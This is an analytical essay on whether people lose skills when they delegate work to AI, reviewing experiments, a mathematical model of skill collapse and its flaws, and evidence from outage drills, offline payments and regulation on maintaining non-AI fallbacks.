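Researchers have tested whether people can still work without AI by giving them an AI tool, taking it away and measuring how well they manage alone. People may do badly because they have lost a skill, which researchers call deskilling, or because the tool did the work and they never learned the skill. *AI as Teammate* (2026), a paper on medical training, says deskilling is simple to remedy in principle, by having people resume the practice that the tool displaced. Deskilling is also fairly easy to detect, because earlier assessments show what the person could do. People who never learned the skill need a teacher, and they have no earlier score that would reveal the problem.

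### Learning with AI and then working without it

The strongest evidence comes from randomised experiments, in which chance decides who gets the AI tool. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) studied nearly a thousand high-school students practising mathematics. Some used a version of GPT-4 that worked like ordinary ChatGPT, some used a GPT-4 tutor that gave hints instead of answers, and the rest had no AI. Compared with the students without AI, grades on the practice problems were 48% higher with the ordinary version and 127% higher with the tutor. When all the students later worked without AI, those who had used the ordinary version scored 17% lower than those who had never had access. The tutor largely prevented this harm.

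The students were still learning the material, so the 17% mostly measures what they failed to learn, not a skill they lost. The tutor's results also show that AI help doesn't have to reduce learning.

Experienced workers can fail to learn in the same way. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, asked 52 programmers to complete two tasks with Trio, a software library that was new to them. More than half had been programming for at least seven years. Half of the programmers could use an AI assistant that could write the full solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI on how Trio works and on reading and debugging code that uses it. The AI group averaged 50% and the others 67%, according to PPC Land's *AI coding tools could be stealing tomorrow's expertise while boosting today's productivity*. The AI group was not significantly faster either, partly because some people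 spent more than 30% of their time writing questions to the assistant. The lack of a speedup may be specific to learning an unfamiliar tool, since Anthropic, where Tamkin works, has found in other data that AI can speed up some tasks by 80%.

Shen and Tamkin watched every screen recording and sorted the AI users into six patterns. Average quiz scores ranged from 65% to 86% in the three patterns where people asked for explanations or worked to understand the code, and from 24% to 39% in the three where they left most of the writing or debugging to the assistant. Participants chose how to use the assistant, so the more curious or able ones may simply have asked better questions. Debugging is the skill a hospital would need to repair an AI-written rota program during an outage.

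Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, tested skills that most adults already have. They ran three online experiments with 1,222 people in the United States. The AI group could consult GPT-5, which already had the solution to each problem, so typing "answer?" was enough to get it. After several problems, they removed the assistant without warning, and both groups worked alone on the same three problems. Participants could skip any problem without penalty.

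| Experiment | Solved alone, AI group | Solved alone, control group | Skipped, AI group | Skipped, control group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first version | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second version | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

Liu and colleagues probably overestimated the gap in their first experiment. They excluded people who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but participants who had AI could meet that threshold even if they could not do fractions. In the second experiment, they tested everyone before anyone had AI, and the gap shrank from 17 percentage points to 6. The difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant.

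The control group had more practice, and the AI group seems to have been less willing to try, but a quarter of an hour is too short for anyone to forget how to do fractions. Liu and colleagues suggest that instant answers make unaided work feel slow by comparison and keep people from finding out what they can do. If so, stronger motivation could close part of the gap. Participants received the same payment whether they solved a problem or skipped it, so they had less reason to persist than a nurse whose patient needs care during an outage.

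In the second experiment, people who said they had mostly asked the AI for answers later solved 65% of the problems alone. Those who had asked for hints solved 76%, about the same as the control group. People who had ignored the assistant solved 89%, well above the control group, even though neither group had used AI. People who chose to use AI differently therefore probably differed in other ways too, so the comparison does not prove that asking for hints protects skill.

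Liu and colleagues tested people immediately, so the effect might have worn off by the next day. They cite a 2025 trial by Barcaui in which undergraduates who had used AI for coursework showed a lasting drop in performance.

Other experiments have had mixed results. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people solving logic puzzles asked for more AI help when it cost them less, and those who had asked for help did worse once it was gone. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) describes an experiment by Karny and colleagues in which AI help improved performance at the time but had no detectable effect on later skill. Shen and Tamkin cite a study, which compared AI to an exoskeleton, of consultants who could do data science with AI but not once it was taken away. The consultants hadn't lost any skill of their own, but an employer who had come to rely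 on their data science would still have to find someone else to do it.

### Doctors and pilots who already had the skill

Researchers can test for deskilling only in people who were competent before the tool arrived. The best-known study is of colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can become cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers 19 doctors at four Polish centres, each of whom had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In late 2021 the centres introduced AI that marks suspected growths on the screen, and used it only on certain days.

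Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before AI was introduced and the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. After adjustment for patients' age and sex, the odds of finding one were 31% lower.

This was an observational study. Doctors were not randomly assigned to encounter AI, and other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382. When the doctors used AI in the second period, they found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, which was also below the original 28.4%. The AI may have made up for only part of a loss of skill, or the new patients may have had fewer adenomas.

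Other results from the Polish centres also make a large loss of skill doubtful. The average number of adenomas found per examination did not fall significantly, and the number of advanced adenomas found was nearly the same. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) considers this hard to reconcile with genuine skill loss. But advanced adenomas are usually larger, so a slightly less attentive doctor might still see them. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, adds that the study has no data on how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which strongly affects how much they find.

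The Polish doctors also never gave up AI entirely, since they still used it on other days. In a Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They counted examinations in which the doctor found a growth of at least 5 millimetres.

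Six experienced doctors found such a growth in 28.3% of examinations before AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% after it was removed. The rates for seven less experienced doctors were 31.9%, 39.5% and 36.3%. Once Pedersen and colleagues adjusted for differences between patients, neither group's rate after the removal differed significantly from its rate before AI.

The trial doesn't rule out a modest loss, since the results for the experienced doctors are compatible with anything from a 24% fall in the odds of finding a growth to a 12% rise. These doctors had gained nothing measurable from the AI, so they may never have relied on it. The order of the phases was fixed, which makes it hard to separate the effect of AI from that of time. Some of the less experienced doctors also performed fewer than 30 colonoscopies in the last phase.

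Yuichi Mori, a co-author of both the Polish and Norwegian studies, told Scientific American that there is "no established solution against deskilling right now". Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the two results may be compatible if deskilling fades once doctors stop using AI. The experienced doctors' final examinations took place an average of about four months after those with AI, which would have given them time to recover any lost skill. That would be encouraging for anyone who wants to take work back, but the trial did not observe doctors losing a skill and regaining it.

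Pilots have worked with automation for much longer. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014), by researchers from NASA and two universities, examined how prolonged use of cockpit automation affects manual flying. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, 16 pilots flew a Boeing 747-400 simulator with different amounts of automation switched off, and the researchers counted significant errors in speed, altitude and course.

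The pilots could still scan their instruments and control the aircraft reasonably well. They had more trouble with mental work such as keeping track of their position without a map display (Werfelman, 2015, *Use It or Lose It*). Casner told Inside Science that a pilot without automation has to "build that picture, rely on it, and update it". If hospitals are similar, a nurse who has used triage software for years could still take a patient's blood pressure, but might struggle to keep track of who in a crowded waiting room should be seen next.

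The pilot study compared levels of automation rather than testing the same pilots before and after years of using it, so it cannot show how much skill they had lost. Evidence on doctors is also thin. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence on skill retention only in the Polish study. *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer* calls the research inconsistent and also covers a trial that found no loss. Randomised experiments give good evidence that people can fail to learn when AI does the work, but the evidence that experts lose existing skills is weaker.

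### The enrichment paradox

These studies cover periods from minutes to a few years, too short to show what happens if people delegate most of their work for decades. Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, try to answer that with a mathematical model. It tracks human skill *H* and the share of tasks that people delegate to AI, *D*, both on a scale from 0 to 1. Skill changes over time according to

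d*H*/d*t* = *α*(*H* + *ε*)(1 − *H*)(1 − *D*) − *βHD*.

The first part is learning, which happens at a rate *α*, only on the tasks that people still do themselves (1 − *D*), and faster when they already have some skill. The small number *ε*, usually 0.01, lets people start learning with no skill, for example through teaching. The second part is forgetting, at a rate *β*, which increases with delegation.

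Delegation changes according to

d*D*/d*t* = *γ*(*K* − *H*)*D*(1 − *D*) + *δD*²(1 − *D*).

*K* is the AI's capability. When *K* exceeds *H*, people delegate more, at a rate set by *γ*. The *δ* term represents social pressure, which makes people delegate more when others do.

If *K* is below 1, the equations have two stable states, to which the system returns after a small disturbance. People either have full skill and delegate nothing (*H* = 1, *D* = 0) or have no skill and delegate everything (*H* = 0, *D* = 1). People who start to move towards the second state practise less, which lowers their skill and makes the AI look better by comparison, so they delegate even more. Park and colleagues took the name from ecology, where enriching the food supply of a prey species can destabilise both the prey and its predators, much as better AI destabilises human skill in their model.

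Park and colleagues then simulated 100 people who follow these rules with some randomness. Average final skill stayed above 0.80 when *K* was below 0.80, but fell to 0.59 at *K* = 0.85, 0.16 at *K* = 0.90 and less than 0.05 at *K* = 0.95. They place the threshold at about 0.85, where skill falls most steeply. When they vary the model's other parameters, the threshold stays between roughly 0.82 and 0.92.

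In the equations themselves, the skilled state stays stable until *K* reaches 1. Park and colleagues attribute the simulations' earlier collapse, at 0.85, to random fluctuations that push people out of that state. The threshold probably also depends on how skilled people are and how much they delegate when the AI arrives. The simulated people begin with an average skill of 0.8 and delegate 10% of their tasks, so an AI with *K* = 0.85 is already better than most of them, and delegation rises from the first step even without randomness. When Park and colleagues start the equations at a skill of 0.95 with 2% delegation, people stay skilled for every *K* below 1.

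### How much practice preserves skill

Park and colleagues also simulated rules that require people to do some tasks without AI. They write that a 20% requirement, or one day in five, would "preserve the majority of human capability", but their results for *K* = 0.9 do not support this.

| Share of tasks people must do without AI | Average skill at the end |
|---|---|
| None | 0.159 |
| 10% | 0.218 |
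| 20% | 0.305 |
| 30% | 0.418 |
| 40% | 0.528 |

With a 20% practice rule, people end up with a skill level of 0.305. That is 92% higher than without the rule, but less than two-fifths of the 0.8 they started with. Only the 40% rule keeps skill above 0.5, the level Park and colleagues mark as resilient.

The equations are more pessimistic still. Suppose that people must do a share *m* of tasks themselves and delegate all the rest. When skill is low, it grows through practice at a rate of about *αm* and shrinks through forgetting at a rate of *β*(1 − *m*). Practice can sustain a substantial level of skill only if

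*m* > *β*/(*α* + *β*).

With the model's standard values, *α* = 0.05 and *β* = 0.03, the minimum is 37.5%. A 20% rule would slow the decline, but skill would eventually fall almost to zero. The simulated figures are higher, perhaps because each run ends after 200 steps and the people in it do not always delegate as much as they are allowed to. The minimum depends only on how fast people forget relative to how fast they learn. With the rates that Park and colleagues fitted to school results, it is about 24%. Nobody has measured this ratio for work that people delegate to AI, so the model cannot be used to calculate how much practice a hospital needs.

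Unreliable AI has a similar effect to a practice rule. In simulations with *K* = 0.9, people ended with a skill of 0.127 if the AI never failed and 0.346 if it was unavailable a quarter of the time. Frequent short outages may therefore leave people better prepared for a long one, if they do the work themselves during the short ones rather than waiting for the AI to return.

A common reply to worries about deskilling is that people can use the time they save to develop other skills. Park and colleagues tested this by adding a second skill to the model. Spending the saved time on the second skill raised total skill slightly if the AI was good at only the first, but people lost both skills if the AI was good at both.

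### Whether the loss is irreversible

The strongest claim in *The enrichment paradox* is that people who have lost a skill could not realistically regain it even if the AI disappeared. Park and colleagues write that a society that delegates for a decade would need centuries of practice to recover. They put the recovery time at about 1/(*αε*), or 2,000 time units when *α* = 0.05 and *ε* = 0.01.

That does not follow from the equations. If the AI is gone, people delegate nothing, so *D* = 0 and the forgetting term vanishes. What remains is

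d*H*/d*t* = *α*(*H* + *ε*)(1 − *H*).

Solving this gives the time that people with no skill need to reach a level *h*:

*t* = ln[(*h* + *ε*)/(*ε*(1 − *h*))] / [*α*(1 + *ε*)].

For *h* = 0.5 and *ε* = 0.01, this is about 4.6/*α*, or 92 units of time. The estimate of 2,000 is more than twenty times too long because it is based on people's initial rate of learning, whereas in the model people learn faster as they learn more. At first, *H* + *ε* doubles about every 14 units, and going from 0.01 to 0.51 takes fewer than six doublings. Another part of the paper gives a recovery time of 77.8 units for the same *ε*, which also contradicts the 2,000.

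Recovery is not much slower than the loss. Suppose one unit of time is a month, and people with a skill of 0.8 delegate everything for ten years. Their skill falls to about 0.02. If the AI then disappears, they return to 0.8 in about eight years.

The rates fitted to school results are much slower. If they are annual rates, people with no skill would need about 350 years to reach 0.5. But people would also forget very slowly, so a decade of complete delegation would lower their skill only from 0.64 to about 0.61, and they would regain it in about another eight years. Recovery from ten years of delegation would not take centuries under either set of rates.

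If *ε* were a hundred times smaller, making teaching that much less effective at getting people started, recovery to one half would take only about twice as long. If *ε* is zero, people with no skill never learn, but people who start with a skill of 0.01 still reach 0.5 in about 4.6/*α*.

The trap in the model therefore requires people to keep delegating. While a highly capable AI remains available, people with little skill have good reason to use it, so they get no practice and do not relearn. This is a form of lock-in, and it can last as long as the AI does. If the AI stops for good, the same equations predict that people will recover. Recovery could still be terrible to live through, because patients could die during a 92-month wait for a working hospital, and the model does not account for those deaths. It also assumes that people have the food, equipment and teachers they need to start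 again.

### The data behind the model

Park and colleagues say plainly that the evidence supports their rates of forgetting but not the threshold, which they call a hypothesis. Even the evidence for the rates is weak. They calculated most of them from a single drop in performance, using

*β* = −ln(1 − decline)/*t*.

For the Polish doctors, a relative decline of 21% over 12 weeks gives a rate of 0.02 per week. A formula with one unknown fits one measurement perfectly even if the theory is wrong, and Park and colleagues acknowledge that such fits have "zero degrees of freedom". If the doctors kept declining at that rate, they would lose about 65% of their ability to detect adenomas within a year. That is hard to reconcile with a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, cited in the Norwegian trial, in which detection without AI did not decline after AI was introduced.

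Some of the results that Park and colleagues use do not measure forgetting. They treat the 17% gap between Bastani and colleagues' students and other students as a decline in skill, although it mostly reflects what the students had not learned. They also treat pilots' 38% failure rate on certain tasks as a 38% loss of skill over 20 years, which assumes that nearly all the pilots could once do those tasks. For the 38%, they cite Casner's paper on pilots' thoughts while using automation rather than Casner's simulator study of manual flying.

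To estimate *K* for real AI, Park and colleagues divided its scores on four tests of knowledge, programming, medicine and law by the scores of human experts, with a maximum of 1. Averaged over the tests, GPT-3.5 had a *K* of 0.57, GPT-4 0.86 and GPT-4.1, from April 2025, 0.96. On this measure AI passed the threshold in March 2023, and GPT-4.1 is so close to the maximum that the tests can barely measure later progress. An AI can also pass a medical exam without being able to run a ward. No collapse in human skill has been documented since 2023. This does not refute the paper's model, because skill might take decades to decline, but a threshold that AI passed years ago without an obvious effect is not much use as a warning.

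The broadest test uses mathematics scores from PISA, an international assessment of 15-year-olds. Park and colleagues fitted the model to 102 results from 15 countries between 2003 and 2022. The model fits closely (*R*² = 0.946) with only three adjustable parameters, while the simpler curves they compared it with fit slightly better but had 16 or 30. However, they used the share of people with internet access to represent delegation, and having internet access is not the same as letting a computer do one's mathematics. A model can also achieve a high *R*² partly by reproducing lasting differences between countries. Falling scores could also be explained by changes in curricula or populations, or by the pandemic in 2022, and Park and colleagues accept that the data can't establish the cause. The data end in the year ChatGPT appeared, so they reveal little about generative AI.

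### From individual skill to organisations and societies

All these experiments measured what individuals could do, and the model treats a society as an average of individuals. But a hospital taking work back from AI would need enough nurses on the same shift who remember how to rank patients, forms that match its current wards, and people who know whom to call when the beds run out. No study here removed AI from a whole organisation and measured how long the organisation took to work normally again.

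*From Future of Work to Future of Workers* (2026) comes closest, with interviews and discussions at a workplace that uses an AI system called RadPlan to plan radiation treatment. Staff said that their manual planning and checking had become less sharp. One feared that if RadPlan were unavailable for a week, "the ground will give way" before they remembered how to cope. A physicist reported always checking the AI's answer and sometimes doubting their own judgement even when they disagreed with it. These accounts suggest how dependence feels to staff, but nobody switched RadPlan off to test how well they could work without it.

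An organisation can also lose a skill without any of its members forgetting it. Suppose the imaginary hospital has 40 nurses who all know how to run triage on paper. Each year 10% leave, and their replacements have only used the software. After seven years, about 19 of the 40 still know the paper system. After 15 years about eight do, and a test of those eight would find no deskilling.

If eight of a hospital's 40 nurses can still do a task without AI, they could probably teach the other 32 within weeks, by taking four each. Once all eight have left, the hospital has to borrow teachers from elsewhere or work from old manuals. So the time a society needs to relearn a task may depend less on how quickly individuals forget it than on whether anyone who can teach it is still working when the AI stops.

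## Drills, design choices and rules that keep a way to work without AI

An organisation can employ people who remember how to work without AI, and keep the forms they would need, but it won't know whether that is enough until it tries working that way. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that people who delegate heavily may still have control if they keep decision rights, replacement options and institutions that can revise the arrangement. A working fallback is one such replacement option.

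The best evidence that a fallback works is that it kept a service going during a real failure. A drill is weaker evidence, because the organisers choose the time and the problem. A rule shows only that somebody is supposed to have a fallback, and a proposal is weaker evidence still. Nearly all the evidence concerns ordinary software, electricity and data links, not AI.

| Measure | Best evidence so far | Main weakness |
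|---|---|---|
| Offline card payments | Real failure | Shops still need electricity |
| Paper and emergency systems in hospitals | Real failure | More work and more errors |
| Restarting a dead grid | Real failure | Operators had help from neighbouring grids |
| Rehearsed crisis teams | Drill | Small studies with no comparison group |
| Manual flying practice | Rule | Nobody knows how much practice is enough |
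| Banks' plans for leaving a supplier | Rule | The replacement can be another supplier |
| Human oversight of high-risk AI | Rule that does not apply yet | A stop button does not do the work |
| Running a whole organisation without AI for days | Proposal | No known trial |

### How to test a fallback

One example is the imaginary hospital's pharmacy, where an AI service forecasts demand and orders drugs. All the numbers are illustrative.

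The hospital first names the function it has to protect, which is keeping 120 critical medicines, such as insulin and antibiotics, in stock. A goal like "keep the pharmacy running" would be too vague to test.

It then maps what this function and its fallback depend on. To order by hand, staff need a stock count, a list of usual quantities and a way to reach the wholesaler. If the list is a spreadsheet in the AI supplier's data centre, and the wholesaler takes orders only through a website that runs there too, the fallback would fail along with the service it replaces. A printed list and a telephone number that a person answers would fix this, unless the telephones also run through the data centre.

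The maximum tolerable outage depends on the stock. The time staff have to place a correct order is the number of days the fastest-depleting medicine will last, minus the number of days the wholesaler takes to deliver. With three days of stock and one-day delivery, they have two days. In a national outage, every hospital would be phoning the same wholesaler. If delivery then took two and a half days, staff would have half a day.

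Next, the hospital stops using the AI's orders for three days. That is longer than it can cope without a working ordering process, so a failing fallback would show up in the stock levels. The software keeps running out of the ordering staff's sight, and an independent pharmacist compares its orders with theirs. The pharmacist ends the test if any critical medicine falls below a day and a half's supply, which leaves time for a delivery.

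The hospital sets the pass marks beforehand and records the results:

| Measure | Normal day with AI | Pass mark | First drill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical medicines checked and ordered on time | 119 of 120 | 114 of 120 | 80 of 120 |
| Orders with a wrong quantity | 1% | 3% | 5% |
| Time from failure to manual ordering | Not applicable | 30 minutes | 125 minutes |

The hospital fails on all three. Checking and ordering 120 medicines by hand takes 12 hours, at six minutes each, but the two people on duty can spare only eight hours between them. More training might reduce the number of wrong quantities, but the hospital also needs a third person or larger stocks.

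Most of the delay occurred because the hospital's plan allowed only the head of IT to order the switch. The service stopped at 09:00 and the duty pharmacist noticed at 09:20, but nobody reached the head of IT until 11:05. A log of only the total delay would not have shown this. The hospital can fix the problem at no cost by authorizing the duty pharmacist to order the switch.

Drills are better at finding faults than at proving that none remain, so passing a later drill would be less informative than failing this one. If a fallback fails each test independently with probability *f*, it passes *n* tests in a row with probability (1 − *f*)^*n*. With *f* = 26%, it would still pass ten in a row about 5% of the time. Ten annual drills would also take a decade, and by then many of the staff and much of the software will have changed.

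### Hospitals working without their usual systems

Practice can improve a crisis response quickly. In *Full-scale simulations to improve disaster preparedness in hospital pharmacies*, Schumacher, Senhaji and colleagues (2022) ran two unannounced exercises at each of four Swiss hospital pharmacies, at least four months apart. The first simulated a road accident and the second a terrorist attack. Staff carried out 69% of the expected actions in the first exercise and 84% in the second. The average time to assemble a crisis team fell from 23 minutes to 5. The true improvement was larger, because the 23-minute average excludes a pharmacy that never assembled a team.

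One pharmacy that already had a written disaster plan assembled its team in five minutes in the first exercise, but it carried out only 71% of the expected actions, about the same as the other pharmacies. The plan seems to have helped people start sooner without making them much better at the work. Even in the second exercise, staff often failed to repeat instructions back to confirm they had understood. Repeating instructions back might have prevented the confusion over what the Swiss operator asked Rome to do in 2003. The study had no comparison group, and its scenarios tested a rush of casualties rather than a loss of software.

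Bae, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested a loss of software directly in *Digital Twin–Based Virtual Hospital Platform for IT Outage Disaster Response Training*. Sixty staff of a South Korean hospital sat in a computer room and took seven simulated outpatients through a virtual copy of the building without the usual records system. They completed every case, in about 25 to 47 minutes each, and all the bills were correct. The session took only about 80 minutes of each person's time, but building the virtual hospital was a separate cost.

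It was also an easy test. It involved 60 people, all of whom had taken part in the previous year's training, while the hospital sees about 3,500 outpatients on a typical day. The scenario assumed that the network and internal messaging, both of which the emergency prescription program needed, still worked. Yet in a Dutch study that Bae and colleagues cite, 85% of the 39 IT failures that disrupted emergency care began with internal network or software errors.

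Planned maintenance allows a more realistic test because it involves real patients. *Strategy for scheduled downtime of hospital information system utilizing third-party applications* describes a 90-minute shutdown at a hospital with 1,936 inpatients. Staff issued 22 prescriptions through an emergency system, and each took almost 19 minutes on average to carry out. But the shutdown began at two in the morning and everyone had advance notice, so a hospital would learn little from such a test about how it would cope with a sudden outage on a Monday morning.

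In real failures, hospitals have usually kept going, though with some difficulty. Scantlebury, Sheard and colleagues (2021), in *What are the implications for patient safety and experience*, interviewed staff at an English teaching hospital that lost its electronic pathology system for three weeks. The hospital recorded no harm to patients, though staff disagreed strongly about whether a major safety incident had been possible. Formal guidance existed, but staff relied mainly on informal workarounds. Improvising these workarounds requires knowing the work well, so staff may be less able to do it after years of delegating to AI.

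Switching to paper brings its own errors. In *A review of prescribing & administration errors*, Mehta, Sloss and colleagues (2019) studied a London critical care unit that lost its electronic system without warning. They compared the paper drug charts of 47 patients with the electronic prescriptions and found 26 medication errors and one missing allergy record. Pharmacists had double-checked only some of the charts because of the timing of the failure. *Emergency Department Workload and Crowding During a Major Electronic Health Record Breakdown* reports a substantial rise in workload and a varied effect on crowding.

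A hospital whose computers fail can often send patients elsewhere, but it may lose that option if nearby hospitals depend on the same supplier. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed Windows computers around the world. *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage* reports disruptions to nearly 1,100 services at 759 American hospitals. More than half of these services were non-clinical or impossible to classify, so the count does not measure harm to patients. Still, a hospital's fallback plan should not assume that nearby hospitals are working normally.

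### Restarting grids and flying by hand

To restart a dead grid, operators need power stations that can start without outside electricity and communications that keep working throughout the blackout. Italy was short of both in its 2003 blackout. The European Union's 2017 network code on electricity emergency and restoration now requires power stations that provide this "black-start" service to test it at least every three years. Since December 2022, the code has also required grid operators and others with a role in the restoration plan to have voice communications that work for at least 24 hours without outside electricity. Twenty-four hours would have covered the whole Italian recovery and the Iberian one of 2025.

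Great Britain's standard for recovering from a blackout sets a maximum tolerable outage for the whole country. By 31 December 2026, the electricity system operator must be able to restore 60% of demand in every region within 24 hours, and all demand within five days.

A black-start test checks whether one power station can start without power from the grid. It doesn't test whether control-room staff can join several stations into a stable grid under pressure. Operators in Spain and Portugal did this after the 2025 blackout, but they also had electricity from France and Morocco. If operators come to rely on AI to plan the order of switching, they will need to practise without the AI as well. They will also need equipment that people can operate by hand, as crews did after the 2015 cyberattack on Ukraine's grid.

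Aviation has gone further than most industries in requiring people to practise manual skills. In 2016 the US transport department's inspector general found that the aviation regulator lacked a sufficient process for ensuring that pilots kept up their manual flying. Since March 2019, US rules have required airline pilots to train in a simulator for several manual tasks, including slow flight, departures and arrivals, and flying with unreliable airspeed readings. Nobody has shown that this is enough practice to maintain their skills.

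What people practice matters as well as how much they practice. The pilots in Casner and colleagues' simulator had more trouble keeping track of their position than controlling the aircraft. A hospital drill should likewise make nurses work out which patients are most urgent. Giving them a completed list and asking them to fill in paper forms would test the easier part of the job.

### Paying when the network is down

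Offline card payments provide some of the best recent evidence, because several countries built a fallback and two of them soon needed it. *Offline payments*, from Sweden's central bank, the Riksbank, explains the method. Normally a shop's terminal contacts the customer's bank before accepting a payment. When the connection is down, the customer inserts a card and enters a PIN, and the card's chip can approve the purchase up to a limit. The terminal stores the payment and sends it once the connection returns, and the bank then takes the money from the customer's account.

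Sweden expanded offline card payments on 1 July 2026. The expansion covers most adults with cards from the participating banks, for purchases of food, medicine and fuel during disruptions of up to seven days. Under the terms in the Riksbank's *Increased possibilities to make offline card payments in Sweden* (2025), shops should be able to accept at least 2,000 kronor per purchase at the card issuer's risk, and new cards should allow enough total offline spending to cover a household's essentials for a week. The participants agreed only that they "shall strive to" do these things. Before the change, just over 10% of small businesses said they could take offline card payments, according to the Riksbank's *Payments Report 2025* (2025).

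Denmark's offline fallback for card payments improved between two real failures. In July 2025 the payment company Nets had an outage of about three hours because a broken component kept it from switching quickly to its backup platform. Nets admitted in *Rare component failure caused service disruption* that many merchants knew too little about the offline option, which worked with only one type of physical card. Supermarkets then began introducing a version that accepts all the main cards and phone wallets.

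The second failure, on 21 May 2026, lasted about five hours. According to Nets' *Operational incident triggered by network issue*, a network error interrupted payments, and the backlog overloaded the system when the connection returned, so Nets had to restart it completely. The new offline mode worked. Danmarks Nationalbank's *Danes are paying more digitally* (2026) reports that many grocery customers did not notice the outage, and that cash and instant transfers between accounts gave people other ways to pay. The central bank helped create the scheme and Nets supplies part of it, so both have an interest in its success, and neither reports how many payments went through. The outage is still good evidence that a fallback can keep an essential service going when its usual system fails.

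Estonia tested its offline card payment scheme in June 2026 by cutting communications to six shops for an hour. BB.LV's *Paying with cards without internet* (2026) reports that the payments generally worked and that only a few people could not buy anything, mostly young people who weren't carrying a physical card. The test was small, but it showed that planners needed to warn people who don't carry one. Danish shops can serve these customers because their offline mode also accepts phones.

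A storm in Latvia on the night of 22 August 2026 exposed a more basic weakness, which is that offline card payments still need a powered terminal. Posuma's *Payment radar* reports that the electricity failed first and mobile-phone masts then used up their backup power within hours. Shops made several hundred offline card sales, but many had no power for their terminals. Südostschweiz's *Mastercard ermöglicht ab 2027 Kartenzahlung auch bei Netzausfällen* (2026) reports that card payments continued in shops with emergency generators. These shops are a practical version of the reinforced nodes in the network models.

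Latvia also has 94 "critical" cash machines with alternative power supplies and extra data links. Of these, 17 failed (18%), while 183 of all 869 cash machines in the country had disruptions (21%). If the two counts measure the same thing, the specially protected machines did only slightly better than cash machines overall. Customers could not reach several of the protected machines because they were in shopping centres that could not open without electricity, so a map of what the machines depended on would have had to include access to the building.

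Latvia's president, Edgars Rinkēvičs, called for better power supplies for critical cash machines (*Valsts prezidents Edgars Rinkēvičs apmeklē Latvijas Banku*, 2026). Posuma, who sits on the central bank's council, suggested that critical phone masts and shops might deserve priority. Putting them first seems the better use of money, since cash is of little use if no shop can open.

Banco de España found that the number of transactions in Spain fell by about 55% on the day of the 2025 blackout. Offline cards could have prevented only part of that fall, because many shops had no electricity.

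All these schemes also assume that the usual system will come back. A shop is paid only when the connection returns, and a Swedish shop needs to store only seven days of payments. The schemes show that people can get through an interruption, but not that they could live without the network permanently.

### What current rules require

The strictest rules on leaving a technology supplier apply to finance. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, insurers and other financial firms since 17 January 2025. When a supplier's technology supports a critical or important function, the firm must identify alternatives and have a tested exit plan. Before signing such a contract, it must assess whether it would become too dependent on one supplier. It must also test its continuity plans at least once a year, including the switch to backup systems. An AI service that a bank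 rents over the internet would normally fall under these rules.

European supervisors can also designate suppliers as critical to the financial system and oversee them directly. Their first list, from November 2025, named 19 companies, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. None was mainly a developer of AI models. DORA addresses shared suppliers better than most rules do, but a bank can comply by planning to switch from one AI service to another, and it does not have to keep anyone who could do the work without AI.

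The EU's AI Act has stronger requirements for human oversight. Developers must design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, stay aware of automation bias, override their output and stop them safely. Organisations that use these systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. High-risk systems include those that triage emergency patients and those that serve as safety components in the supply of electricity or water.

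None of these duties applies yet. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* that an amendment, in effect since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. When the duties apply, a hospital will need a way to stop its triage software, but the oversight duty will not require it to have nurses who can then rank patients on paper.

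Official guidance for industrial control systems comes closer to requiring a human fallback. In December 2025, cybersecurity agencies from the United States, Australia and several other countries published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. Operational technology monitors and controls physical equipment, such as pumps and electrical switches. The guidance warns that operators who rely on AI may lose the manual skills they need when it fails. It advises keeping people responsible for safety decisions and planning for AI failures, but it is voluntary and sets no penalty for companies that ignore it.

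Latvia regulates the banking service itself, whatever technology supports it. According to Latvijas Banka's *Access to critical financial services*, certain banks must let customers buy up to €200 of basic necessities by card when the internet or the card infrastructure is down. A further duty, to give organisations another way to submit payments when online banking fails, was due to take effect on 1 December 2026. Under rules like these, a bank that replaced its software with AI would still have to provide the service when the AI stopped. But customers can still be unable to buy food even when their bank follows the rule, as happened in the August storm.

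### What spare capacity costs

The owner of a fallback pays its full cost but receives only part of the benefit. Suppose keeping the imaginary pharmacy's fallback ready costs €100,000 a year, the annual chance of a serious outage is 5%, and the fallback would save the hospital €1 million in such an outage. The expected saving is €50,000 a year, so a hospital that considers only its own budget will drop the fallback. If the fallback would also save neighbouring hospitals €2 million by sparing them a rush of diverted patients, the total expected saving rises to €150,000 a year. The fallback is then worth its cost, but the hospital has no financial reason to keep it unless someone else contributes or a regulator requires it.

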